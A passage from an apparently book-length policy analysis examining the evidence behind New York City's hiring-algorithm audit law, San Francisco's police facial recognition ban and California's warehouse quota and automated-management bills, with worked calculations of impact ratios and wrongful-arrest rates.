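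Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, whose New York affiliate opposed the bill in 2020, so they may have been quick to notice its faults. But they published their data and code, so other researchers can check the counts.

### What missing data does to a ratio

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for a large majority.

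Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the published ratios. Suppose the 100 men and 100 women in the earlier example applied alongside 20 people who didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be:

40 ÷ (100 + 20) = 0.33

If all 20 were women and the software selected them all, it would be:

(40 + 20) ÷ (100 + 20) = 0.50

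The method holds the men's rate fixed at 0.5, and dividing by it gives impact ratios of 0.67 and 1.0. The employer publishes 0.8, but the real ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.0.

The applicants who leave the question blank are unlikely to all belong to one group, so the researchers also tried a milder assumption, that these applicants divide between groups in the same way as those who answered. In the example, 10 of the 20 would be women. The table adds a case the researchers recommend but the law doesn't require, in which the auditor also reports how many of the applicants who left the question blank were selected by the software.

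| What is assumed about the 20 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio for women | Highest ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| Any number may be women; nobody knows how many were selected | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 are women; nobody knows how many were selected | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Any number may be women; the software selected 9 of the 20 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

In the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption, and 28% under the milder one. These percentages show how little the audits rule out. They don't estimate how many tools discriminate, because both assume that the software rejected every unknown applicant assigned to the group.

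The last row of the table is the most useful for anyone designing such a law. The vendor usually knows whom the software selected, even if it doesn't know their race or sex. If vendors reported how many applicants of unknown race or sex were selected, the range would narrow about as much as it does under the milder assumption, and nobody would have to guess.

### What auditors saw and the public did not

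Interviews by Groves and colleagues suggest that the published audits are more favourable than audits overall. Auditors told them that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though they couldn't find out why.

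The auditors have an interest in stricter rules, which would bring them more work, but their account fits employers' incentives. Wright and colleagues estimate that an employer that ignores the law risks at most $547,500 a year in fines. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives rejected applicants and federal regulators material for a discrimination case, which can cost much more.

Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but vendors often hold the records, and some refused access or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor said that the rules gave so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is.

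The law did make some employers learn about their own software, but it gave them little reason to tell anyone else what they learned. One auditor compared clients' reactions to low ratios with the stages of grief, starting with the claim that they must have sent the wrong data and ending with acceptance. Other auditors said the audits had started conversations about AI that their clients had never had before.

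### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Even a working hotline would have received few complaints, because applicants rarely know that software has assessed them, let alone whether the rules cover it.

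The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence and how the results were posted. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department relied on lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union to identify the 32 companies. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had looked only at companies that had published something, and such evidence would be among those that had not.

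In its response, the department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, get technical help, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and sometimes ask for demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had reported, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect a crackdown, but they report the refusals as well as the promises.

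The refusals matter more than the promises, because employers that publish nothing remain very unlikely to hear from the department. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed "significant enforcement gaps" among three developments employers should know about. Another was an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and so regulates results as well as paperwork.

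### Better evidence from elsewhere

Researchers who did not depend on the law have learned more about hiring software. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three language models that match résumés to job descriptions, changing only the names on the résumés. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests, and names associated with women in only 11%.

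Jiafu An and colleagues got a different result for women in 2025. They asked five large language models to score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. The differences amounted to roughly one to three percentage points in the chance of being hired.

These experiments can isolate the effect of a name, which the New York audits can't. But the experiments tested general-purpose models in a laboratory, not the products that employers buy, and AI companies have since replaced most of those models. Both experiments found that Black men did worse. Their results for women differ, perhaps because they used different kinds of models and different tasks, so neither result should be generalised to hiring software as a whole.

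The strongest evidence on how AI changes hiring comes from a 2025 field trial by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel. A recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines, to an interview with a person or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month, and fewer reported sex discrimination. The trial measures marginal risk because it compares the AI with the human interviewers the firm would otherwise have used. It doesn't show what happens when software decides whom to reject, which was the council's concern.

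A lawsuit may eventually produce evidence on that question. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying that more than 100 employers that used its software had rejected him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent and so could itself be liable. In May 2025 the judge let Mobley pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday had said in court papers that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

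Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But in court, unlike in New York's audits, a plaintiff can demand internal documents, and the company cannot simply decide that the rules don't apply to it. The case supports the view that existing law can reach some AI harms, although few rejected applicants will have both Mobley's persistence and a lawyer.

The lawsuit also exposes a gap in Local Law 144, whose audits don't cover age. Wright and colleagues note that the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, also concerned age, because the system automatically rejected older applicants. An employer using such a system could have passed a New York audit with a perfect score.

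### Why the law produced so little

The law gave the public 116 audits, about half of which had at least one low ratio. It also gave other legislators a useful, detailed record of how such a law can go wrong. One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed called the law "the first pancake", the one that always comes out badly. But nobody can use the audits to find out what the council did not know in 2020, which was how many New York employers used hiring software, how often that software discriminated, and whether it discriminated more than the recruiters it replaced.

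The most damaging choice was to let employers decide for themselves whether the law covered them, without having to tell anyone. The council could have required every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it used no covered tool. These filings would have supplied the missing count of covered employers, and the city could have punished a false statement more easily than a failure to publish an audit.

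Earlier results also disappeared because employers posted the audits on their own websites, and some put each new audit at the same address as the old one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would keep a public archive. This would cost an employer that already has an audit almost nothing, and the twelve organisations had asked for something similar in 2020.

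The legal risk of publishing an audit is harder to fix. Casper and colleagues expect mandatory documents to make companies more careful because a court might see them. In New York, the same risk seems to have discouraged employers from publishing, because ignoring the law was cheaper and rarely had consequences. The argument therefore holds only if a company can't easily avoid writing the document. A city could raise fines until hiding a bad audit costs more than publishing it. It could also promise employers that courts won't use published audits against them, but rejected applicants would then lose some of the evidence they need. Higher fines seem better, provided that someone looks for violations.

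The audits also don't compare the software with human recruiters, who discriminate too, as researchers have documented for decades. If employers had to report impact ratios for their human screeners as well, the results would show whether the software made disparities larger or smaller. Many employers already keep the records, because federal law requires them to track the race and sex of the people they hire.

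New York arguably never gave evidence-seeking rules a proper test, because the department's rules exempted most of the tools and hardly anyone enforced the rules for the rest. But industry lobbied for the narrow definition, and other industries will do the same. Estimates of what a disclosure law will reveal should account for lobbying that narrows it.

The earlier calculation included a disclosure rule that costs 1 and always reveals whether a harm is real. Suppose instead that it does so only with probability *q*. The rule is most useful when the chance that the harm is real is 0.10, the point at which the expensive limit and doing nothing are equally good choices for legislators without evidence. There it gains 90 × 0.10 × *q* − 1, or 9*q* − 1, on average, so it is worth passing only if *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. A law with a public register and a clear scope would probably meet that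 threshold, but Local Law 144 probably did not once employers could exempt themselves.

The New York City Council has since taken a more direct approach to a related question in *Local Law 25* (2026), which orders the city to study how automated employment tools affect employees and to publish a report.

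## Whether cities were right to ban police facial recognition early

New York's hiring law let employers use any tool, provided they published an audit. Two years earlier, San Francisco's supervisors had instead barred city departments from using facial recognition, and did not ask for any measurements first.

San Francisco's supervisors voted to ban police facial recognition on May 14, 2019, and Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor, cast the only vote against. In the ordinance, they formally found that the technology's tendency to endanger civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" and that it will make racial injustice worse. The police had tested the technology on booking photographs and stopped in 2017, so the supervisors had no local record of harm or benefits to weigh.

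### A stop caused by a licence-plate reader

Press accounts trace the ordinance to Denise Green, a city bus driver. Mehrotra (2019) reports in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* that six officers forced Green out of her Lexus and onto her knees at gunpoint because a machine had flagged the car as stolen. The city spent $500,000 settling the lawsuits.

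The machine was an automated licence-plate reader, which photographs number plates and checks them against a list. The case did not involve facial recognition. The reader had misread a 3 as a 7, and the stolen vehicle was a GMC truck.

Green's case is a weak argument for banning facial recognition, but it does give fair reason to worry about how officers treat an automated match, since nobody compared the plate or the car with the alert before drawing a gun. The ordinance now addresses that mistake by requiring officers to confirm a plate reader's result with the California Department of Justice before they detain anyone.

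Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who sponsored the ordinance, described the rest of it in a fact sheet, *"Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance" & Facial Recognition Ban*. A department that wants any other surveillance technology needs the board's approval, which the board may give only if the benefits outweigh the costs, civil rights are protected and no community suffers a disparate impact. Every year the department must report how it used the technology, who received the data, what complaints came in and how much it cost, along with crime statistics that help the board judge whether the technology works. The city controller audits compliance. San Francisco wrote a fairly thorough evidence-seeking rule for its other surveillance tools in the same ordinance that banned facial recognition outright.

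Twenty-five privacy, civil rights and justice groups backed the ban in a letter that April. Peskin could also point to Proposition B, a "privacy first" measure that voters had approved in November 2018, which gave the ordinance some democratic support in addition to the argument from rights. Daniel Castro, who argued against slowing AI development seven years later, wanted safeguards on police use instead of a ban.

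Supporters had different fears. The 25 groups warned that facial recognition threatened people of colour and would "supercharge biased government surveillance". Brian Hofer, who chaired the privacy commission in neighbouring Oakland, told Mehrotra he was most concerned that the software would get *too good*. More accurate software would ease much of the worry about misidentification but increase Hofer's. A ban addressed both concerns, whereas an accuracy standard would not have addressed both.

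### What the tests showed

Peskin's fact sheet mentions "numerous research studies" without naming any, but two were already well known.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. No program got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong, but one got 34.7% of darker-skinned women wrong. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from finding them in a database, though, and police don't arrest people based on such guesses.

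In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran a test that was closer to police work. It used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Eleven of the 28 were people of colour, who made up about a fifth of Congress, so the software misidentified roughly 10% of the members of colour and 4% of the rest.

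Amazon objected to the ACLU's confidence threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. The ACLU had left it at the default of 80%, but Amazon recommended 99% for police and said it had found no false matches at that setting, even with a much larger collection of faces. The objection is reasonable, although a higher threshold also misses more true matches. But Amazon had chosen the default, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of its police customers, told the news site Gizmodo in January 2019 that it didn't use a threshold at all.

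The test also shows why searching large databases is dangerous. The software made about 13.4 million comparisons (535 × 25,000) and 28 errors, or about one error per 480,000 comparisons. Yet it misidentified one in 19 members of Congress, because it compared each member with 25,000 photographs. At the same error rate, each search of 10 million photographs would produce about 21 false matches.

In December 2019, seven months after the vote, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, published better evidence. It had tested 189 programs on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. When comparing one photograph with another, many programs falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. When searching a database, as police do, false matches were more common for Black women. But some programs showed no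 such gap, and the fairest were among the most accurate.

The supervisors were right about the direction of the bias, though they had weaker evidence than they would have had by Christmas. With the federal results, a city could have adopted a milder rule that let its police buy only the programs that did well.

### Why an error rate in a test is not a rate of wrongful arrests

A false match leads to a wrongful arrest only if no one who handles it afterwards catches the mistake. Under the New York City police policy in *Facial Recognition* (NYPD, 2026), staff review the software's possible matches by hand, and a match alone does not justify an arrest.

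Suppose a police department runs 1,000 searches, and the culprit's photograph is in the database for 400 of them. In tests, the software lists the culprit 90% of the time when the photograph is there, which gives 360 useful lists. The other 640 searches can list only innocent people. If analysts throw out the results of 95% of those searches, 32 go to detectives, and if detectives make an arrest in a quarter of these cases, they arrest eight innocent people. If the analysts throw out 99%, the detectives arrest one or two, even though the software is equally accurate in both cases.

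Police departments also run facial recognition software on worse pictures than most laboratories use. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in June 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if his officers used it by itself.

The checks are also less independent than they look. Software picks out whoever most resembles the suspect, so a witness who then sees that person in a photo array is quite likely to choose them. The witness's choice therefore adds little to the evidence from the software. This happened to Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident. The witness picked his photograph, according to Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025). Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he told reporters that the police were looking for a man who was 5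 feet 6 inches tall.

In Biometric Update's *NYPD's new facial recognition policy sparks immediate calls for a ban*, New York's police said they have never arrested anyone on a match alone. They can say this truthfully because a match followed by a contaminated identification satisfies the rule against such arrests.

### The first victims

When San Francisco's supervisors voted, the harm they feared had already happened to someone, but they had no way of knowing. In February 2019, three months before the vote, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks after a false face match, and he spent ten days in jail. The *New York Times* reported his case in December 2020.

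The first publicly known wrongful arrest involving facial recognition was that of Robert Williams. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video had picked out his photograph. The *New York Times* published the story on June 24, 2020, and Boston's city council passed its ban the same day. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and several towns in Massachusetts had passed theirs before any such arrest was publicly known.

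Supporters of later bans cited Robert Williams's case. It is hard to say how much it added, because a Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd a month before his story appeared, and cities across the country were already reconsidering what their police should be allowed to do.

The secrecy around these searches helps explain the delay. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reports that Miami police arrested protesters after face matches but wrote only that they had used "investigative means". Defence lawyers learned about the matches from a television station. In Jacksonville, officers left a face match out of their report on a man they had arrested for selling $50 of cocaine. Legislators who wait for documented cases would therefore depend mostly on police records, which may leave out the searches.

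### Seventeen bans, and the gaps in them

The Markup reviewed 17 bans on police use. In six of the cities, officials acknowledged that the police might still be able to use other people's facial recognition:

- Pittsburgh, Boston, Madison and Alameda exempted technology that other government bodies run, or used similar language. Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh councillor who voted for the ban under protest, told the council, "This does not stop facial recognition."
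- Madison's police also said they could use matches that businesses supplied.
- Easthampton's police would accept a match from another police agency but not from a business.
- Northampton's police chief thought both were allowed. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the law forbids spending even staff time on facial recognition, so the chief was misreading it.

San Francisco's ban had a similar problem. In 2020 the city's police circulated a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun, and a regional intelligence centre that the ban doesn't cover ran a search and sent back a name. The police said officers had already recognised the man, and promised not to use such matches in future. But the *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban, without getting a match, and that Austin's police had asked for at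 least 13.

Portland, Oregon, went furthest. Its 2020 ban also covers private businesses open to the public, such as shops and restaurants, because city staff had concluded that companies were collecting much of the information. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, which it had never lobbied before.

Some of these gaps may be unavoidable. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup that police can find it hard to establish whether a tip came from facial recognition, and worried that officers would ignore a rule that was too strict about this. The concern is fair, but a ban that allows outside matches without any record of them is bad for everyone who wants evidence, because police still act on the matches and the city has no search to count.

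### Known wrongful arrests over known searches

By June 2026, more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The man, Dillon, told police he had been more than 300 miles from the McDonald's where someone had tried to lure away a child, but they countered his alibi with a face match. After they cleared him, he sued the Jacksonville Beach police and others with the ACLU's help.

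Nobody knows how many facial recognition searches police have run, so the rate of wrongful arrests is unknown. Clearview AI, which sells police a search engine for faces, told the BBC in 2023 that US police had used it nearly a million times. Thirteen wrongful arrests in a million searches would be about one in 77,000, but the arrest count covers every vendor and includes only cases that became public, while the search count covers only Clearview and comes from its chief executive.

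New York offers a better calculation. The Legal Aid Society, the city's largest group of public defenders, has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The police ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), which draws on press coverage of a city report. CaraComp sells face-comparison software, so it is not a neutral source. If every year had been like 2025, the police would have run 130,000 searches in five years, and the rate would be:

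7 ÷ 130,000 = about 1 in 18,600

But the police ran far fewer searches in earlier years. They made 9,850 requests in 2019, according to official figures that techyes reproduces, and five years at that level would be 49,250 searches. Legal Aid also can't know about every case, because it does not represent every defendant, police release some people before a lawyer gets involved, and an innocent person may plead guilty without learning that software picked them out. The true number of wrongful arrests could easily be several times higher.

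The number of searches is uncertain too. Biometric Update's *NYPD not true blue when it comes to facial recognition transparency* describes emails about the NYPD's use of Clearview, though officials had denied using it. Press reports put that use at more than 11,000 searches. In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society (2025) asked for an investigation into searches that a police intelligence unit had not documented and others run through the fire department.

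| Assumption | Wrongful arrests | Searches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases, twice as many searches as in the 2025 count | 7 | 260,000 | 1 in 37,100 |
| Known cases, 2025 volume every year | 7 | 130,000 | 1 in 18,600 |
| Known cases, 2019 volume every year | 7 | 49,250 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Ten times the known cases, 2025 volume | 70 | 130,000 | 1 in 1,860 |
| Ten times the known cases, 2019 volume | 70 | 49,250 | 1 in 700 |

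The highest rate is more than 50 times the lowest, and the public record is consistent with both. Uncounted searches make the rate look higher than it is, and unreported arrests make it look lower. The two errors don't neatly cancel, because unlogged searches are also the most likely to lead to arrests that nobody connects with the software.

Arrests are arguably a better denominator than searches, since most searches don't lead to one. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in 2019 that 7,024 requests in the previous year had led to 1,851 possible matches and 998 arrests, about one arrest for every seven requests. If that ratio held, 130,000 searches would have led to about 18,500 arrests, and seven wrongful ones would be about 1 in 2,600. With ten times as many wrongful arrests, the rate would be 1 in 260. Most people would find that much more troubling than 1 in 18,600,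 the rate per search with seven wrongful arrests, though both figures could describe the same police department.

Detroit's known rate of wrongful arrests per search is nearly 90 times New York's. Its police averaged about 125 searches a year, according to reports they gave a civilian board, and made three wrongful arrests that became public between 2019 and 2023. That is 3 in 625, or about 1 in 210. Detroit's police may have been far more careless, but wrongful arrests there are also likely easier to find, because the department reports its searches and local lawyers know to ask about them.

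Even an exact rate would not show how much risk the software adds, because detectives without it rely heavily on witnesses, who are often wrong. Mistaken witnesses contributed to well over half of the US convictions that DNA evidence has overturned. But the software also changes who is at risk. A 2016 Georgetown study that Mehrotra cites found that one in two Americans was in a face database that police could search. Without such a database, Dillon would probably never have become a suspect in a crime 300 miles away.

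### Whether the searches catch criminals

There is little peer-reviewed research on the benefits, and much of it comes from one group. In 2022 Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues reported in *Government Information Quarterly* that racial disparities in arrests were larger in cities whose police used facial recognition. In 2024 an overlapping team reported in the journal *Cities* that the technology had reduced homicide and other serious violence without widening racial disparities in arrests for violent crime.

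The later study has the stronger design. It followed 268 US cities from 1997 to 2020 and compared changes in violence over the same years in cities that adopted facial recognition and cities that had not. This controls for lasting differences between cities, but not for whatever else a police department was doing when it bought the software, such as installing cameras or hiring analysts. The small number of searches is another reason for caution, because a department that runs 125 a year is very unlikely to change a large city's murder rate with them.

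The two studies could both be right, because one covers arrests more broadly and the other covers arrests for violence. The software may help with serious crimes and do damage when police use it for minor ones, which would support Detroit's policy of limiting it to violent crimes and home invasions.

### The case from precaution

San Francisco's ban had little downside in 2019, because the police weren't using the technology and the supervisors could repeal the ban whenever they liked. If the loss from the repealable rule in the earlier calculation had been 1 instead of 10, the threshold for passing it would have been 0.01. The evidence from the 2018 tests was easily strong enough to meet that threshold.

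The argument has weakened as the software has improved, because a ban now gives up more than it did. New York's police rewrote the section of their policy on disparate impact in November 2023 to reflect what they called major improvements in accuracy. A wrongful arrest can ruin someone's life, but it isn't the kind of catastrophe that Sunstein thinks would justify a precaution with unknown downsides. A city relying on precaution alone should have set a date to review its ban. New Orleans and Virginia have since loosened theirs.

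The best reply on the ban's behalf is that New York's police kept the technology under safeguards, as Castro had proposed, and did not always follow them. The inspector general for the city's police reported on November 17, 2026 that the department largely complied with the city's surveillance disclosure law but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief. CaraComp reports that about 8,700 searches in 2025 went without the supervisor's review that department policy requires, which is meant to catch false matches. It describes those searches as a third of the total in one place and as the intelligence division's in another, so it is unclear which searches they were.

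Detroit shows that safeguards can sharply limit police use of facial recognition. Its first policy, from 2019, did not prevent the arrest of Robert Williams, but the city tightened the rules in a 2024 settlement with him. In 2025 its police ran nine searches, one of which was productive, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. At that level, strict rules have nearly the same effect as a ban. But Detroit adopted them only after a wrongful arrest and a lawsuit, while San Francisco adopted its ban without either.

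The early bans were a reasonable precaution, but they should have included a review. Strict safeguards would now be a better choice for a city that can enforce them, but New York's record suggests that many cities can't.

### The case from rights

People who object to the searches themselves will care little about the arithmetic above. Guariglia (2025) wrote *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that considers the technology too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not".

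In 2020 New York police used facial recognition in their search for Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser whom they accused of shouting into an officer's ear through a megaphone. People who think the police were wrong to use it are worried that police could identify anyone at a protest. The case illustrates that worry better than a wrongful arrest would, because the software apparently found the right man.

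This argument is strong for scanning crowds and identifying protesters, because people who expect the police to recognise them may stay at home, and nobody can count how many do. It is weaker for investigating a robbery by comparing a still from a shop camera with booking photographs. Detectives have always done this more slowly with books of mugshots, and it intrudes only slightly on everyone else if the database holds only people whom the police have arrested. The intrusion grows with the size of the database. Clearview's holds billions of pictures from the internet, and CaraComp reports that New York's police made nearly 100 approved requests in 2025 to search Customs and Border Protection's photographs.

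San Francisco banned all of these uses together. Even without evidence of wrongful arrests, the rights argument justified banning live scanning and the identification of protesters, and it still does. It did not obviously justify banning searches of booking photographs, which the supervisors could have put through the approval process that the same ordinance created. They may have feared that a narrow permission would widen, as it did in New York. But that is a prediction about police behaviour, and a city that relies on it is arguing from precaution rather than from rights.

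### Whether a ban stops the evidence

A ban prevents a city from learning how police facial recognition performs on its streets. San Francisco can't run a trial in which detectives get face matches in a random half of cases, or report how many of its matches were wrong. No one can measure the ban's effect on crime there either, because the police said they weren't using the technology before the ban.

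Researchers can still study the many US police departments that never had a ban, but most of them have produced very little evidence. New York has used facial recognition since 2011. Amnesty International's *USA* (2025), which draws on thousands of police records from a five-year lawsuit, reports that the department stopped tracking the software's accuracy in 2015 because the error rate was too high. After the city passed a disclosure law in 2020, the inspector general found that the department's first disclosures lacked the detail needed to audit how officers ran searches, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys*. Allowing police to use a technology therefore doesn't by itself produce evidence about it, and Detroit's police produced some because they had to report to a civilian board.

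A department could keep the useful records at little cost. For each search, including any it asks another agency to run, it would log the candidates the software returned, the officer who approved the result, any arrest that followed and how the case ended. It would also have to tell the defence about the search. With those records, a city could replace the guesses in the table above with a measured rate within a few years.

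A city that bans the technology after using it already holds much of this information. Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* that Milwaukee's police now operate under a ban, but cases involving earlier searches are still in the courts, where defence lawyers are asking about accuracy and disclosure. Milwaukee could publish how many searches it ran, how many led to arrests and how many of those cases collapsed. A ban is a good time to require these figures, because the police no longer have a programme to protect.

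## What worker protections rested on

Workers can report firsthand what management software does to them, and unions can take those reports to a legislature. With face recognition, by contrast, police departments held most of the records that would have shown how often matches led to wrongful arrests. Between 2021 and 2026, unions backed several bills on automated management and automation, mostly in California. The evidence for them ranged from years of injury records to a single estimate of lost jobs.

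### Warehouse quotas

California's Assembly Bill 701 began with complaints about injuries that Lorena Gonzalez, then a member of the state assembly, heard from warehouse workers, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. One former Amazon worker, Barrera, told The Markup (2021) that a manager wrote her up for using the bathroom, a five-minute walk each way, three times in a shift. Two days later her badge no longer opened the building, and she learned that Amazon had fired her. She became an organiser for the Warehouse Worker Resource Center, which sponsored the bill with the Teamsters union and the Los Angeles County Federation of Labor.

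Legislators also had data on injury rates, which the sponsors of most early AI rules lacked. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 701* (2021) cites federal figures showing that warehouse workers get hurt almost twice as often as private-sector workers overall. It also cites the Athena Coalition, an alliance of groups critical of Amazon, whose analysis of the company's own records put its injury rate at nearly twice that of the warehouse sector. Close to 90% of the workers Amazon recorded as injured had to miss work or accept restricted duties, and those who missed work were away for an average of five and a half weeks.

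More injury figures came out while the legislature was considering the bill. Four days after the assembly passed it, a *Washington Post* analysis of federal safety data found that Amazon's warehouses seriously injured workers at nearly twice the rate of other companies' warehouses. In June the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of four unions, reported that Amazon's rate was 80% higher in 2020, according to Gizmodo.

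Amazon took no official position on the bill but disputed what the figures meant. A spokesperson told NPR that young and newly hired workers were more likely to claim muscle and joint injuries, and that Amazon employed many of them, Michigan Public (2021) reported. Some invented numbers show how much this could explain. Suppose such workers get hurt twice as often as everyone else, and make up 60% of Amazon's warehouse staff but 30% of its competitors'. Amazon's injury rate would then be higher by a factor of:

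(0.6 × 2 + 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 2 + 0.7) = 1.6 ÷ 1.3 = 1.23

The gap is 23%, well short of 80%. Amazon could have settled the point by publishing its injury rates by age and length of service, though even then a fast pace might be the reason so many of its workers were new.

The evidence linking injuries to quotas was weaker. The figures compare Amazon with other companies, many of which also set quotas, so they can't separate the effect of quotas from the effects of Amazon's robots, products or record keeping. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2021), a letter from a coalition of business groups, called the link a "false premise". It argued that employers have no reason to set impossible targets because injuries and staff turnover cost them money. It also said that members generally base targets on what the vast majority of workers have already achieved, which automatically allows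 time for safety.

That last argument works only if workers were taking their breaks when the employer measured them. A worker who handles 100 items an hour over eight paid hours would finish 750 items with three ten-minute bathroom trips, like Barrera's, and about 783 with one. If most people put off going because they fear a warning, the "historical" target ends up near 783, and a worker at the same pace who goes three times misses it.

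The law avoided the dispute over causes. It forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules. Employers must describe each quota in writing, and workers who think a quota broke the rules can demand 90 days of their own speed data. The Chamber correctly replied that denying breaks was already illegal. But a worker who doesn't know the quota has trouble proving that it made breaks impossible, so the duty to disclose was arguably the more useful half of the law.

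Employers also objected that the bill presumed retaliation if a company disciplined someone within 90 days of a request for quota information. A worker who asked every three months would always have that protection. But employers could rebut the presumption, and after talks with business groups, legislators gave companies 30 days to fix a problem before certain lawsuits could go ahead.

### What the quota law brought out

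The law took effect in January 2022. The California Labor Commissioner's Office received 168 reports of violations in the law's first year, according to its *AB 701 Legislative Report*. Of these, 87 alleged that quotas kept workers from using the bathroom, and 93 alleged that quotas prevented compliance with safety standards.

In California, the office combined employment records, injury data and workers' complaints into a list of 1,105 employers that the law probably covered and wrote to all of them, which New York City never did for its hiring audits. Only 361 replied, but the office knew from its list which employers had not. By late December investigators had visited 654 employers and issued 550 demands for documents.

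The legislature had also asked for quota data from warehouses with above-average injury rates, evidence that was missing from the 2021 debate. The office had identified these warehouses but did not yet have their quotas. Its report also does not compare injuries before and after the law, so it can't show whether the law has made workers safer. Researchers could test this by comparing injury trends in large California warehouses with trends in smaller ones, which the law exempts, and in states without a quota law.

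Amazon held some of the best evidence on pace and injury. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, reported from company documents that in 2020 an internal team had linked the speed of work to injuries and recommended changes that the company did not adopt. Amazon answered that a second team had reviewed the analysis and found it invalid. Legislators had voted in 2021 without knowing about either review.

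California fined Amazon nearly $6 million under the law in 2024 for failing to provide quota notices. The labor commissioner told KQED that the company's peer-to-peer evaluation system was exactly what the law was meant to prevent. An attorney at the Warehouse Worker Resource Center, which had helped workers alert the state, asked what failing to provide even notices implied about the rest of the law.

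### Automated discipline and dismissal

Gonzalez later left the legislature to lead the California Federation of Labor Unions. In 2025 the federation and the Teamsters sponsored Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have required employers to warn workers about software used in decisions on pay, schedules or discipline. It would also have barred them from relying primarily on software to fire or discipline anyone, and given workers a right to appeal to a person.

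The evidence was thinner than for the warehouse bill. BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced the bill, cited more than 550 "bossware" products on the market and cases in which such systems had mistakenly led to firings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 7* (2025), again used the example of Amazon's abandoned résumé software, which both sides had cited in New York five years earlier. The number of products shows that vendors expect demand, but nobody estimated how many workers had lost jobs through software errors, or how often human managers fire people by mistake.

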